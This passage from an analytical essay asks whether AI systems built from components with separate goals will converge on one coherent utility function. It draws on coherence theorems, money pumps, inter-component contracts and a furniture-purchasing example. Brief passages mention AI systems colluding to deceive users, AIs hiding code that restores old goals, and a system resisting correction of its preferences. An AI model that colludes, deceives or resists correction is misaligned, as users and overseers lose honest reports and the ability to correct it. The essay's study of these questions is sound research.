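Thornley also disputes the broader claim that theorems already settle the matter. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reconstructs the usual argument from two premises. The first is that theorems show an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its behaviour fits expected-utility maximisation. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies. Thornley rejects the first premise because none of the theorems people cite for it shows this.

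Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not cover what happens to an agent that violates the theorem's conditions. Neither does Leonard Savage's, which differs mainly in deriving the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that gives every possible state a nonzero probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that agents need complete preferences.

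Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's argument from vulnerabilities. Omohundro shows that an agent should avoid cyclic preferences, then assumes that preferences without cycles form a full ranking. The furniture maker's veto committee is a counterexample, because its preferences have no cycles but don't rank every pair of options.

Completeness matters for the other conditions too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it. In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argued that the pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore lose the arguments for the rest of expected-utility theory, although the argument against cyclic preferences still holds.

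Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other, where a negative amount means someone would have to pay the agent. If the agent can't be money-pumped, the amounts for any series of moves that ends where it began must add up to zero or less. For example, a company that would pay $3 to move from supplier Z to Y, and $2 to move from Y to X, must demand at least $5 to move from X back to Z.

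Shah acknowledged that this theorem also assumes completeness, since the function must give a figure for every move. The veto committee has no figure for moving from the fast contract to the slow one, because its delivery component ignores money and would refuse the move at any price. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. They eventually agreed about the mathematics, but Shah still thought it unreasonable to accuse earlier writers of a major error, since a summary in English rarely lists every assumption of a theorem.

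One commenter found completeness quite reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe a highly capable, economically useful system without it. Wentworth's financial market is a good candidate because it performs a valuable function, is hard to exploit, and does not rank every distribution of wealth among its traders.

### Planning without a full ranking

The rules above deal with one offer at a time or depend on what the company has refused. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that an agent can avoid both kinds of loss by comparing whole plans. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or gives up a sure gain. The strict composite is unexploitable but not opportunistic, because it missed the $10.

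Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers only plans that its preferences allow from the current decision onward, and it discards any that was worse than another plan available at an earlier decision. In the souring tree, this excludes ending with slow timber at $1,010. In the sweetening tree, it excludes keeping the original contract, because a plan of two swaps leads to the same timber for $990. The agent can still choose freely between slow timber at $990 and fast timber at $1,200, and the rule never makes it choose against its preferences.

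The proof also covers uncertain offers, which Wentworth had left as an open problem. The most general result under uncertainty uses backward induction. An agent that instead makes a new plan at each step gets the same protection only if the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

Petersen's assumptions still exclude some composites. A composite's preferences must not contain a cycle that includes even one strict preference, so the three voting components that made the company pay $3 a lap would not qualify. The composite must also have a single set of probabilities. If one component thinks timber will probably rise and another thinks it will probably fall, they have to settle on one forecast before the proof applies. Kotawala's projection method could produce a shared forecast for questions with known logical relations, without changing what either component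 values.

Some component must also have access to all the plans. This planner would need the delivery component's ranking of delivery times and the price component's ranking of prices, but no exchange rate between them. It would discard any plan that another plan beats on one ranking and at least ties on the other, then choose among the rest by any method, such as a coin toss.

Petersen next asks whether such an agent would come to act as if it had complete preferences, a process called trammelling. No trammelling occurs if unexpected offers only give the agent new routes to options it already knew about. Some can occur if the offers bring new options, but Petersen proves a limit on how much for preferences that rank options within separate groups but not between them.

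The furniture maker's contracts don't divide this way. The company ranks fast timber at $900 above both slow timber at $1,000 and fast timber at $1,200, but it can't rank the last two against each other. Another of Petersen's results covers this case. The agent can still choose freely among options it can't rank against one another, as long as it ranks no other option above any of them.

Wentworth objected that this defines trammelling too narrowly. Once the agent picks a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan, so the rule may just move all the trammelling to the start. Petersen and Eric Chen had compared the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. When the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but that does not mean it had to choose hay.

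How much this dispute matters for a composite depends on how far ahead it plans. A plan for one timber order ends in a week, and the next order can favour the other component. A ten-year plan for everything the company does would make the composite act as if it had one goal for the whole decade, even if it chose the plan by tossing a coin.

### Whether full immunity is worth the cost

An AI system might not acquire a complete ranking, even if only a complete ranking could prevent every loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects three claims about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across many kinds of intellectual work: that a money pump supports each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that advanced AI will avoid exploitation, and that knowing an AI maximises expected utility helps predict what it will do.

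His objection to the first claim concerns continuity. Suppose the furniture maker adds a compliance component that refuses any risk of illegally logged timber, whatever the price. The company would pay $1 to remove a 10 per cent risk, and the same to remove a one-in-a-million risk. Each payment reduces the risk, so the company never suffers a guaranteed loss, though many people would call the spending wasteful. A component with an absolute veto can therefore make a composite violate continuity without exposing it to a money pump.

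Bales disagrees with Thornley about completeness. He suspects that the pump for it succeeds when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, though he says he can't treat the question fully in his paper. He also suggests ways to repair the argument about continuity, such as using a formal model that doesn't require continuity or accepting continuity as a simplifying assumption. These repairs make his objection to the second claim more important, because that objection applies whichever conditions the pumps support.

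That objection compares removing an exploitable preference with other uses of the engineers' time. An exploitable preference does harm only if someone can find and use it, and removing it doesn't protect the system from fraud, threats or traders with better information. The engineers could have spent the same effort improving the system's understanding of financial markets.

Bales offers company boards as evidence. Many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce the same cycles as the furniture maker's three voting components, yet commercial competition has not eliminated majority voting. Such cycles may rarely lose companies much money, or voting may have benefits that outweigh the losses. This evidence applies better to slow decisions than to fast ones, because a board makes few decisions at a meeting and its members would notice if someone kept asking them to reverse the last one.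 A purchasing system that trades with other software thousands of times a day has less protection.

A system with cyclic preferences can also have reasons to oppose removing the cycle. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing its successor. If the successor prefers A to C, it will spend money to get A where its designer would rather have C. Similarly, removing the voting components' cycle means overruling one of the three majorities, and the two components in that majority will oppose the change.

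Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that work on making AI capable will probably push it closer to maximising expected utility, mostly in situations it often meets and most strongly where exploitation is a real danger. The furniture maker, for example, might choose consistently among the five suppliers it uses every week but not among hundreds it has never used.

### Conflict that behaviour does not reveal

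Bales objects to the third claim for the same reason Shah gave in 2018. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so knowing that an AI maximises one does not rule out any behaviour.

Lucius Bushnaq argued similarly against Thornley that decision theory concerns only what an agent does, so an agent that consults a record and acts as if it has complete preferences does have them for the theory's purposes. Thornley replied that the argument from exploitation can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies what the preferences are about. An agent that keeps paying to change from vanilla to strawberry to chocolate ice cream and back has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades.

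This leaves many possibilities open for an AI of unknown design. Bales concludes that predictions require independent knowledge of which goals such systems are likely to have. Builders of a composite often have some of that knowledge. The furniture maker's engineers trained one component on delivery times and another on prices, so they have little reason to suspect a hidden preference for changing suppliers on particular dates. Training does not always produce the intended goal, but a supplier cycle that costs $3 per round is much more likely to be a mistake than a preference.

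Grace replies to Shah that a prediction about AI needs only a change in probabilities, and that conflict among a system's actual preferences can make some behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. Grace compares the car with the couple who can't agree on mountains or sea to another whose passengers are happy to stay where they are. An observer could assign both cars the same goal because neither is moving, but only the couple in conflict have a reason to change what they are doing.

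The couple in conflict are also a veto committee. No one can pump money out of them, because each partner will reject anything that makes that partner worse off. But they have a reason to change, because they are missing an arrangement both would prefer, perhaps the mountains this weekend and the sea next weekend. Grace's pressure can therefore act on a composite that is completely safe from exploitation. The pressure might also end in an agreement to take turns, with one partner still preferring the mountains and the other the sea.

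Grace does not claim that this pressure is strong. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles, even after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. She leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform, but assumes for the sake of argument that it would.

### What a fixed exchange rate adds

If outsiders can easily make a composite repeated offers one at a time, and nothing blocks the sequence, the composite can avoid exploitation only by giving up cycles in its choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. But it doesn't have to rank every pair of options. It can use vetoes to avoid sequences of swaps between unranked options that would leave it worse off. It can also capture the gains that vetoes would miss if it has a shared planner, consistent forecasts and enough knowledge of future offers.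 A composite can therefore avoid exploitation without a complete ranking, and so without one unified goal, unless its components can neither remember past offers nor refuse swaps between options they can't rank.

A fixed exchange rate still has an advantage when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the company again pays $500 to gain one day and refuses to pay $200 to gain another, but the first offer comes in March and the second, unexpectedly, in April. No outsider has exploited it, since each supplier charged for a service.

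Petersen's rule would have excluded this result if the company had known about both offers in March. Thornley's rule does not help in April, because the company is then choosing between one day gained for $500 in total and two days for $700, and neither is worse than the option it turned down in March, which was to gain nothing and spend nothing. But a company that valued every day at $300 would have refused the March offer and accepted the April one, and a company that valued every day at $600 would have accepted both. Neither company needs a record or knowledge of later offers to avoid the waste.

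The engineers could add a patch that keeps later choices consistent with earlier ones. Once the company had paid $500 for a day, it would never refuse one for less, and once it had refused to pay $600, it would never pay more than that. These two decisions would put the value of a day between $500 and $600, and later ones could narrow the range further. Here avoiding waste does push the composite toward a single rate, even though no one intended it to have one. The effect would be strongest for trade-offs the company makes every week. A choice between cheap timber and the survival of a local sawmill might come up once in ten years, so the patch would have almost no earlier choices to match.

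## How contracts between components could merge their goals

A composite that relies on vetoes can miss gains that would benefit all its components, so they have a reason to make deals. In his 2019 essay, Wentworth treated committees with vetoes as stable. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that the members would contract with one another until the committee acted on a single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) illustrates the idea with another pizza order. John and David must share one pizza, and they value the toppings as follows.

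| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Strangers will offer John and David other pizzas in exchange for the one they share, and either John or David can veto a trade. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes keep them from getting from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

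Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up one of these vetoes. Whether both gain depends on how likely each exchange is. Suppose they don't know which pizza they will start with, and they expect a single offer, with a 10 per cent chance that it will let them exchange mushroom for anchovy and a 40 per cent chance that it will let them exchange anchovy for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes completely, John gains 0.7 on average and David loses 0.2, so David will refuse to sign.

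Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 0.25. The first exchange adds 0.1 to the chance of anchovy, and the second subtracts 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The chance of anchovy stays the same, while 0.1 of probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni.

| Exchange | Probability | Effect on John | Effect on David |
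|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom to anchovy | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Anchovy to pepperoni | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Both together | | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The chance of anchovy doesn't change, so how much John and David like anchovy doesn't matter. Both gain as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. With these utilities, both gain if David gives up his veto with any probability between one in eight and one in two. John does best at the top of that range and David at the bottom, so they can still bargain over the exact probability.

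### Why only a single ranking is stable

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the system prefers one option to another and ranks a third option against neither. Here, the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom and rank anchovy against neither. Wherever such a gap exists, the members can sign a contract like John and David's. One member gives up a veto for certain, and the other gives up a veto with whatever probability keeps the chance of the third option constant. (Both exchanges must have some chance of coming up.)

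One time in four, the contract gives John and David a full ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The rest of the time David keeps his veto, so they rank anchovy above mushroom but don't rank it against pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell count this as utility maximisation too, because a utility function that scores pepperoni and anchovy equally fits everything the pair will do. They prove that such a function exists for any preferences without cycles or strong gaps. Options that aren't ranked against each other fall into groups. For any two groups, every option in one is preferred to every option in the other, so numbering the groups in order gives a utility function.

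A committee therefore either has a strong gap, which gives it a reason to change its preferences, or already maximises a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only a single maximiser is stable under contracts, unless bargaining breaks down.

However, the equal score for pepperoni and anchovy is fragile. Suppose someone starts offering pepperoni with a free drink. Both prefer it to plain pepperoni, but David still prefers anchovy to either, so the strong gap returns and they need another contract. Timber prices can change by a cent, so for nearly every pair of timber contracts that the furniture maker can't rank, there is a slightly better or worse version of one that it still can't rank against the other. Its components would have to sign a great many contracts with each other or agree on a general rate for trading days against dollars.

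They also have less to gain than John and David. Suppose the price component sometimes lets the company swap slow timber at $1,000 for fast timber at $1,200, and the delivery component sometimes lets it swap that fast timber for slow timber at $990. If the two changes leave the chance of fast timber the same but move 0.1 of probability from the $1,000 contract to the $990 one, the company saves an average of $1 per order. The delivery component gains nothing, because both of those contracts are for slow timber. To get its agreement, the price component would have to offer it a slightly higher chance of fast timber. Each extra percentage point costs an average of $2 per order, so an offer of half a point would use up the whole saving. The contract would also have to cost less than $1 per order to negotiate, write and enforce.

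### What the merged goal would look like

The economist John Harsanyi worked out what form a group's ranking must take if it respects the wishes of the group's members. The theorem comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*. It has three conditions, which Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state as follows:

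1. Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
2. The group's preferences satisfy them too.
3. The group respects unanimity. If every member is indifferent between two options, so is the group. If at least one member prefers the first option and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

The lotteries have known probabilities, which everyone accepts. The group's utility W is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

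W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

in which b is a constant and the weights can all be positive. For the furniture maker, U₁ could be minus the number of days until delivery and U₂ minus the price in dollars. The ratio of the two weights is then the value of a day. Fast timber arrives five days sooner for an extra $200, so a company that values a day at more than $40 buys fast timber, and one that values it at less buys slow.

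The theorem does not determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato point out that they depend on the scale used for each member's utility. Measuring delay in hours instead of days, for instance, would divide the first weight by 24. This is compatible with Drexler's remark that there is no canonical way to combine several agents' utilities. Harsanyi's second condition is a bigger limitation here because it assumes that the group already has coherent preferences, and the dispute is about whether a composite will acquire them.

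*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves a result that does not need this condition. In the paper, two players jointly choose a machine's policy, which specifies what the machine will do in every situation. They can also choose between policies at random. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both players, and the Pareto optimal policies are exactly those that maximise some weighted sum of the players' expected utilities. If a composite's components took every opportunity that was good for all of them, the composite would therefore act as if it were maximising such a sum, even though nobody had given it preferences of its own.

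One of the weights can be zero, so a policy that serves one player and ignores the other also counts as Pareto optimal. A component would not voluntarily sign a contract that ignored it, since each player will insist on doing at least as well as it could without a deal. Critch lists this among the problems his theory leaves open.

### When components disagree about the facts

John and David's contract works because they agree on how likely each offer is. If David thought the chance of exchanging mushroom for anchovy was 2 per cent instead of 10, he would give up his veto with a probability of at most one in ten. John would still demand at least one in eight, so they couldn't agree. Wentworth and Lorell recognise that differing beliefs can prevent a deal, but suggest that bets or insurance might make one possible.

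Bets create a different problem. Suppose the delivery and price components have separate budgets, and a broker offers them a contract on the price of timber. If timber rises, the delivery component receives $20 and the price component pays $25. If it falls, the delivery component pays $25 and the price component receives $20. The delivery component assigns a 60 per cent probability to a rise, and the price component assigns a 60 per cent probability to a fall. Each has an expected gain of 0.6 × $20 − 0.4 × $25 = $2, so both accept, and the company loses $5 whether timber rises or falls.

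The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity, because the components want the same thing for contradictory reasons. In 1995, he proved that it makes Harsanyi's approach fail in general. Suppose two members and their group each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the group respects unanimity, and the members rank at least one pair of options the same way. Then, if the members have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities. Mongin and Pivato sketch the reason for a case with two states of the world. The group's expected utility has two terms, one for each state, but the weighted sum of the members' expected utilities has four. In general, the four terms combine into two only if the members share their probabilities or their utilities.

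One fix is to ignore spurious agreements. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) require the group to respect unanimity only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. Under this rule, the furniture maker could turn the broker down even though both components wanted to accept.

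Averaging can discard information, though. In an example adapted from Mongin and Pivato, both components start out giving firm X a 49 per cent chance of being cheapest, firm Y 2 per cent and firm Z 49 per cent. The delivery component then learns that Z won't be cheapest, and the price component learns that X won't be. Each now gives Y about a 4 per cent chance, so their average is also about 4 per cent, even though their combined evidence proves that Y will be cheapest. The components should therefore share their evidence as well as their probabilities.

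Critch takes the opposite approach. He lets the players act on their disagreement and gives up fixed weights. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will show a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that they will show a green one. An equal split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

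A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. Whatever the colour, it would give Alice the whole cake only if Alice's weight were at least two-thirds, and Bob the whole cake only if Alice's weight were at most one-third. Critch proves that an optimal policy must in effect multiply each player's weight by the probability that player assigned to what the machine has since observed.

Suppose the furniture maker's components signed such a contract with weights that valued a day at $100. The delivery component assigns a 90 per cent probability to a rise in timber prices, and the price component assigns it 10 per cent. If timber prices rise, the delivery component's weight grows ninefold relative to the price component's, and the company values a day at $900. If they fall, it values a day at about $11. The fast contract costs $40 for each day saved, so the company would buy it after a rise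 and refuse it after a fall. If the delivery component won three such bets in a row, the company would value a day at $72,900.

Contracts of this kind can therefore bring a composite close to a single goal in a way its owner would not choose. Almost all the weight goes to whichever component has predicted best, even if the owner cares little about that component's goal. Both components expected to gain when they agreed to the contract, but the owner bears the result.

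Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and have decided to keep disagreeing. If components disagree only because they have read different data, they have less reason to bet and more reason to exchange the data. Critch notes that a player might even give up some weight in return for the other's information. Some disagreements would remain after the exchange, since Kotawala's components still gave conflicting forecasts after seeing each other's quotes.

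### Keeping to the contract

Once offers start to arrive, at least one party may regret the contract. If John has mushroom and the last offer is anchovy, he would be better off using the veto he gave up. It would take a court or concern for his reputation to hold him to the contract, but engineers can delete a component's veto from the code. They can also restore it, so the contract holds only as long as they are willing to leave the code alone.

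Foresight is a more awkward assumption. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but when they trade they compare each pizza only with the one they have. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that it fits a system whose preferences a designer or training process has shaped in advance. The components of such a system need not bargain, because the designer or training process merges their goals.

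If the components also look ahead when they trade, a mushroom pizza may be worth having because someone might exchange it for sausage. Its value then falls as the remaining offers run out, or if the components learn that few people nearby want mushroom. The contract would have to specify how the components should respond to these changes, which would make it longer and harder to agree on. Components with such foresight might not need a contract, since Petersen's planning rule avoids sure losses without one.

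Bargaining can also fail because each side keeps its valuations private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and it is uncertain whether a sale would benefit both, no voluntary arrangement without an outside subsidy can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place. John and David's deal could survive some dishonesty. John might exaggerate his dislike of anchovy to make David give up his veto more often, and David might exaggerate his liking for it to give up his veto less often. But as long as both rank the toppings honestly, a probability of one in four will still look like a gain to both.

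The furniture maker's deal is more fragile, because the delivery component gains nothing unless the price component offers it something extra. If the delivery component doesn't know that half a percentage point is the most the price component can give up without ending up worse off, it might hold out for more and lose the deal. The engineers may be able to prevent this, because they wrote the scores they trained the components on.

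### Whether components can bargain

Drexler observed that components that are fixed functions can't negotiate. He also lists conditions that would make it easier or harder for more flexible AI systems to work together. He is writing about systems that collude to deceive their users, but a contract between components needs much the same conditions. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that make repeated decisions in full view of one another, and harder among many systems with different histories and opposed aims, especially if each makes a single decision that the others can't see.

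The furniture maker has only a few components and they interact every month, which favours a contract between them. But its engineers could start a fresh copy of each component for every order and give it only the data it needs. Drexler considers this a natural way to build such systems. A fresh copy would not remember a contract from the previous order, so the engineers would have to store the contract and make each new copy follow it.

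Components built on language models can negotiate in words, but they also need to predict how a deal will turn out. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) tested a closely related ability, whether models can forecast their own success and costs. They gave six models 93 programming tasks and asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task in one attempt and how many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost) it would use.

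The models solved between 75 and 81 per cent of the tasks, but their average forecasts ranged from 61 to 93 per cent. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast better than someone who quoted the average success rate for every task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview forecast that it would use about 1,800 tokens per task, but it used about 56,000. The question described the task but not the tools the model would have, which may explain some of the errors. Newer models have since replaced all six.

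Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated an auction to find out what these errors would cost. A model received its payment only if it solved the task, and it lost $2 if it failed. If p is its forecast of success, the lowest price at which it expects to break even is

(token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p.

The buyer's maximum price was a random amount up to $1. GPT-5.2's average forecast of its success rate was 63 per cent, which gives a price of $1.16 before token costs, too high to win. Its actual success rate of 81 per cent would have given a price of 48 cents. Because its forecasts varied from task to task, it still won 5 per cent of the auctions, but it earned only 0.6 cents per task. With perfect forecasts of which tasks it could solve, it would have earned 38.5 cents per task. Gemini's forecasts were overconfident, so it bid low, won 85 per cent of the auctions and earned about 30 cents per task,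 more than any other model.

The researchers next gave each model its success rate on the other tasks and the size of its forecasting errors. The average forecast rose from 73 to 81 per cent, close to the actual rate of 79. Average profit barely changed, falling from 8.5 to 8.2 cents, because the models still couldn't predict which tasks they would fail.

A builder may not want components to bargain at all if central assignment works as well. On 50 tasks, a market in which the six models bid for work solved 23, while a single model that assigned the work centrally solved 27. An earlier run of the same market had solved 29, so the difference could easily be chance. Bidding for work is simpler than merging goals, and these models gained no clear advantage from it over central assignment.

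### Competition that changes goals without a contract

Separate AIs could also develop similar goals because partners reward some goals more than others. Suppose timber firms and their customers use AIs that can rewrite their own goals and partly inspect one another's. An AI whose only goal is low prices has a reason to break its promise to pay once the timber arrives. Sellers can see this and demand payment in advance or refuse to deal. If the AI adds keeping promises to its goals, sellers will offer it better terms, and it may end up paying less than before, which would make the change worthwhile even by its original goal.

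Two AIs could go further and each adopt a share of the other's goal. This would solve the enforcement problem, since neither would want to break the agreement. But each would gain even more by pretending to change, or by hiding a program that later restored its old goal. Each would therefore have to spend resources checking the other's code, and perhaps its own.

Extreme competition might leave little of the AIs' original goals. If partners always choose the AI that gives the most weight to treating partners well, every AI has to give it slightly more weight than its rivals. This would continue until almost nothing else is left only if many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, a small disadvantage is fatal, all the AIs have the same technology, and they fail to agree on a limit. Even then, they might not converge on one goal. An aggressive AI may do well among passive ones but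 badly against another aggressive one, in which case a mixture of the two would persist.

The components of a composite are far from meeting these conditions. The furniture maker's delivery component doesn't have to win partners to stay in use, and it can't rewrite its own goals unless the engineers let it. Similar goals would not necessarily make a composite more unified. Two components that each care most about getting computing time for themselves have the same kind of goal, but they will compete for the same budget every month.

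## How builders repair inconsistent composites

The components of most composites can't rewrite themselves or sign contracts with one another, so the people who build and maintain the composites have to make the repairs. The furniture maker's engineers want to stop two kinds of loss. The company forfeits a deposit whenever the budget component rejects an order too late, and it pays $3 whenever a broker leads the three voting components through a cycle of suppliers. The engineers have six main options, which range from a few lines of code to a new system.

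A consistency check is a program that tests the components' outputs against a rule before the company acts on them. It could hold each deposit until the budget component approves the order, much as Kotawala's projection corrects forecasts before anyone bets on them. A shared record gives the components the same facts about what the company has paid, promised and refused. This removes conflicts caused by missing information, but a delivery component that has the price of timber will still pursue only delivery.

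An approving component reviews each series of orders as a whole and can block it. If it blocks only series that leave the company worse off by every component's ranking, the components keep their separate rankings. If it gives every order a single score and approves the highest, its own ranking determines which of the other components' proposed orders the company places. A central coordinator has more control, because it also decides what the other components work on. If it instructs the supplier component to find oak within ten days for under $1,000, that component's own preference for punctual firms matters only where the instructions leave it a choice.

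In joint training, the engineers adjust all the components together according to how well the whole system performs. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher score, requires one number for each result, so the engineers have to decide how many dollars a day's delay is worth. They could avoid that decision while each component had its own score. Finally, they can replace the composite with a single model. This ends the conflicts that arise because one component lacks information about what another is doing, but a single model can still be inconsistent. The models that Ford and colleagues tested valued the same flight in two ways.

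| Repair | What it fixes | Effect on the components' goals |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | contradictions that its rule describes | none |
| Shared record | conflicts caused by missing information | none |
| Approving component | harmful series of orders that it recognises | none, unless it scores everything on one scale |
| Central coordinator | duplicated, missing or clashing work | the coordinator's goal takes priority |
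| Joint training | conflicts that recur during training | training pushes them toward one score |
| Single model | conflicts between components | one model replaces them, usually with one set of instructions |

### When a rebuild pays for itself

Suppose the company spends $5 million a month on materials and loses 0.2 per cent of it, or $10,000, to late rejections and supplier cycles. A $20,000 check that stops nearly all of this loss pays for itself in about two months. Without the check, a $1 million rebuild that stopped the whole loss would pay for itself in a little over eight years. If the check is already in place and only $500 a month is still being lost, the same rebuild would take almost 167 years to pay for itself, because the check already provides most of the savings that could have justified it.

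A larger buyer might decide differently. If a retailer spends $5 billion a month and still loses the same share of it after patching, it loses $500,000 a month, so even a $10 million rebuild would pay for itself in 20 months. A developer that sells one purchasing system to thousands of companies is in a similar position if it can charge them for the improvement.

A rebuild could also recover its cost by doing the work better. The furniture maker would need to gain almost $28,000 a month from it to recover $1 million in three years. Stopping the last leak would provide $500 of that. The rest, about 0.55 per cent of what the company spends, would have to come from cheaper timber, fewer late deliveries or lower running costs. A better purchasing system could plausibly achieve this, so for a company of this size the case for integration depends much more on performance than on preventing exploitation.

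### Faults that nobody has found

Critics of composites can answer that patches fix only known faults. An outsider who can no longer profit from the supplier cycle will look for another fault to exploit. How much this favours a rebuild depends on how often new faults appear. Suppose each one costs $10,000 in the month it takes to find and another $20,000 to patch, for a total of $30,000. With one new fault a year, a $1 million rebuild that prevented them all would take 33 years to pay for itself. With one a month, it would take less than three. But the rebuilt system would have undiscovered faults too, so it would take longer than this to pay for itself.

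Some repairs don't remove the inconsistency they are meant to fix. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences still form a cycle. A trader can charge the system to move from bananas to apples and from apples to pears, then swap the pears for oranges and the oranges for bananas for free. The trader now collects two fees per cycle instead of three, but can keep collecting them. Grace guesses that such repairs are rarer than ones that help, but isn't sure. Such repairs seem most likely where different teams maintain different components and nobody looks at all the rankings together.

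Training might remove faults without anyone having to find them. If a composite's score depends on its profit, the score falls each time the composite goes around a supplier cycle, and training should weaken the behaviour that led to the loss. After an AI shopkeeper sold metal cubes for less than they cost, Anthropic similarly suggested that reinforcement learning could reward sound business decisions and discourage such sales.

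For this to work, the score must cover the whole composite. Each component in the supplier cycle already votes exactly as its own score rewards, so training the components separately would leave the cycle in place. The fault must also occur often enough to be detected. If the cost of an order varies by about $50 for unrelated reasons, training would need roughly 1,100 examples of the $3 cycle to distinguish the loss from chance. If one order in 10,000 contains the cycle, that would take 11 million orders. Engineers could speed this up with a simulated broker who offers the cycle on every order, but they would have to think of the cycle first.

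### Ngo and Shah against Drexler

Ngo and Shah both argued in 2019 that integrated systems would overtake Drexler's services because they would do the work better. Their arguments did not depend on leaks of this kind.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) points out that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly. To write his essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He doesn't see how one service could have understood the ideas while another wrote about them. He accepts that advanced AI may consist of modules, but he expects modules that training shapes freely to outcompete those whose roles people specify or can even understand. If many services need the same mental faculties, he thinks unifying them in one system would probably be more efficient, and that the system could also pick up new tasks without retraining.

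Ngo also describes how a composite could become more unified without anyone replacing it. When a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems then consolidate into one that makes its own decisions, perhaps with a goal like maximising shareholder value. Even if every other service has a narrow task, the one that combines them for new purposes would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it could be dangerous by itself.

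Shah based his prediction on the record of end-to-end training, in which engineers train a whole system on its final result instead of assembling it from parts with separate tasks. This approach had already overtaken more structured methods in computer vision and language processing. He expected it to win at any particular task given enough data, computing power and model size, but granted that structured systems cope better with unfamiliar situations. Two years later he refined his view, predicting that structured systems would perform the most complex tasks at any given time. Integrated systems would gradually take over those tasks while people found harder ones for structured systems. He expected this pattern to hold until AI was slightly beyond human level and made no prediction after that. If he is right, composites will face pressure to integrate during that period but won't disappear.

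In sections 12 and 13 of his report, Drexler replies that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. A unified agent with general abilities would have to contain the equivalent of all the services and a way to coordinate them. Combining everything in one system would hide this complexity without reducing it. Separate components also let builders test each part and reuse the ones that work. In section 17, Drexler acknowledges that end-to-end training is powerful but asks what inputs and what objective could train one system to hold conversations, guide vehicles and do AI research. He still concedes that people will probably build unified general agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to.

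Ngo was right that one system could provide the abilities needed for many services, since builders now use the same general language models for research, programming and customer service. But they often run several copies of a model, give each a different role and connect them, which looks more like what Drexler described. Researchers can test whether the copies do better than one agent working alone.

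### Single agents compared with teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others, a coordinator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or both. The table shows a single agent's success rate and the relative change for the worst and best teams.

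| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
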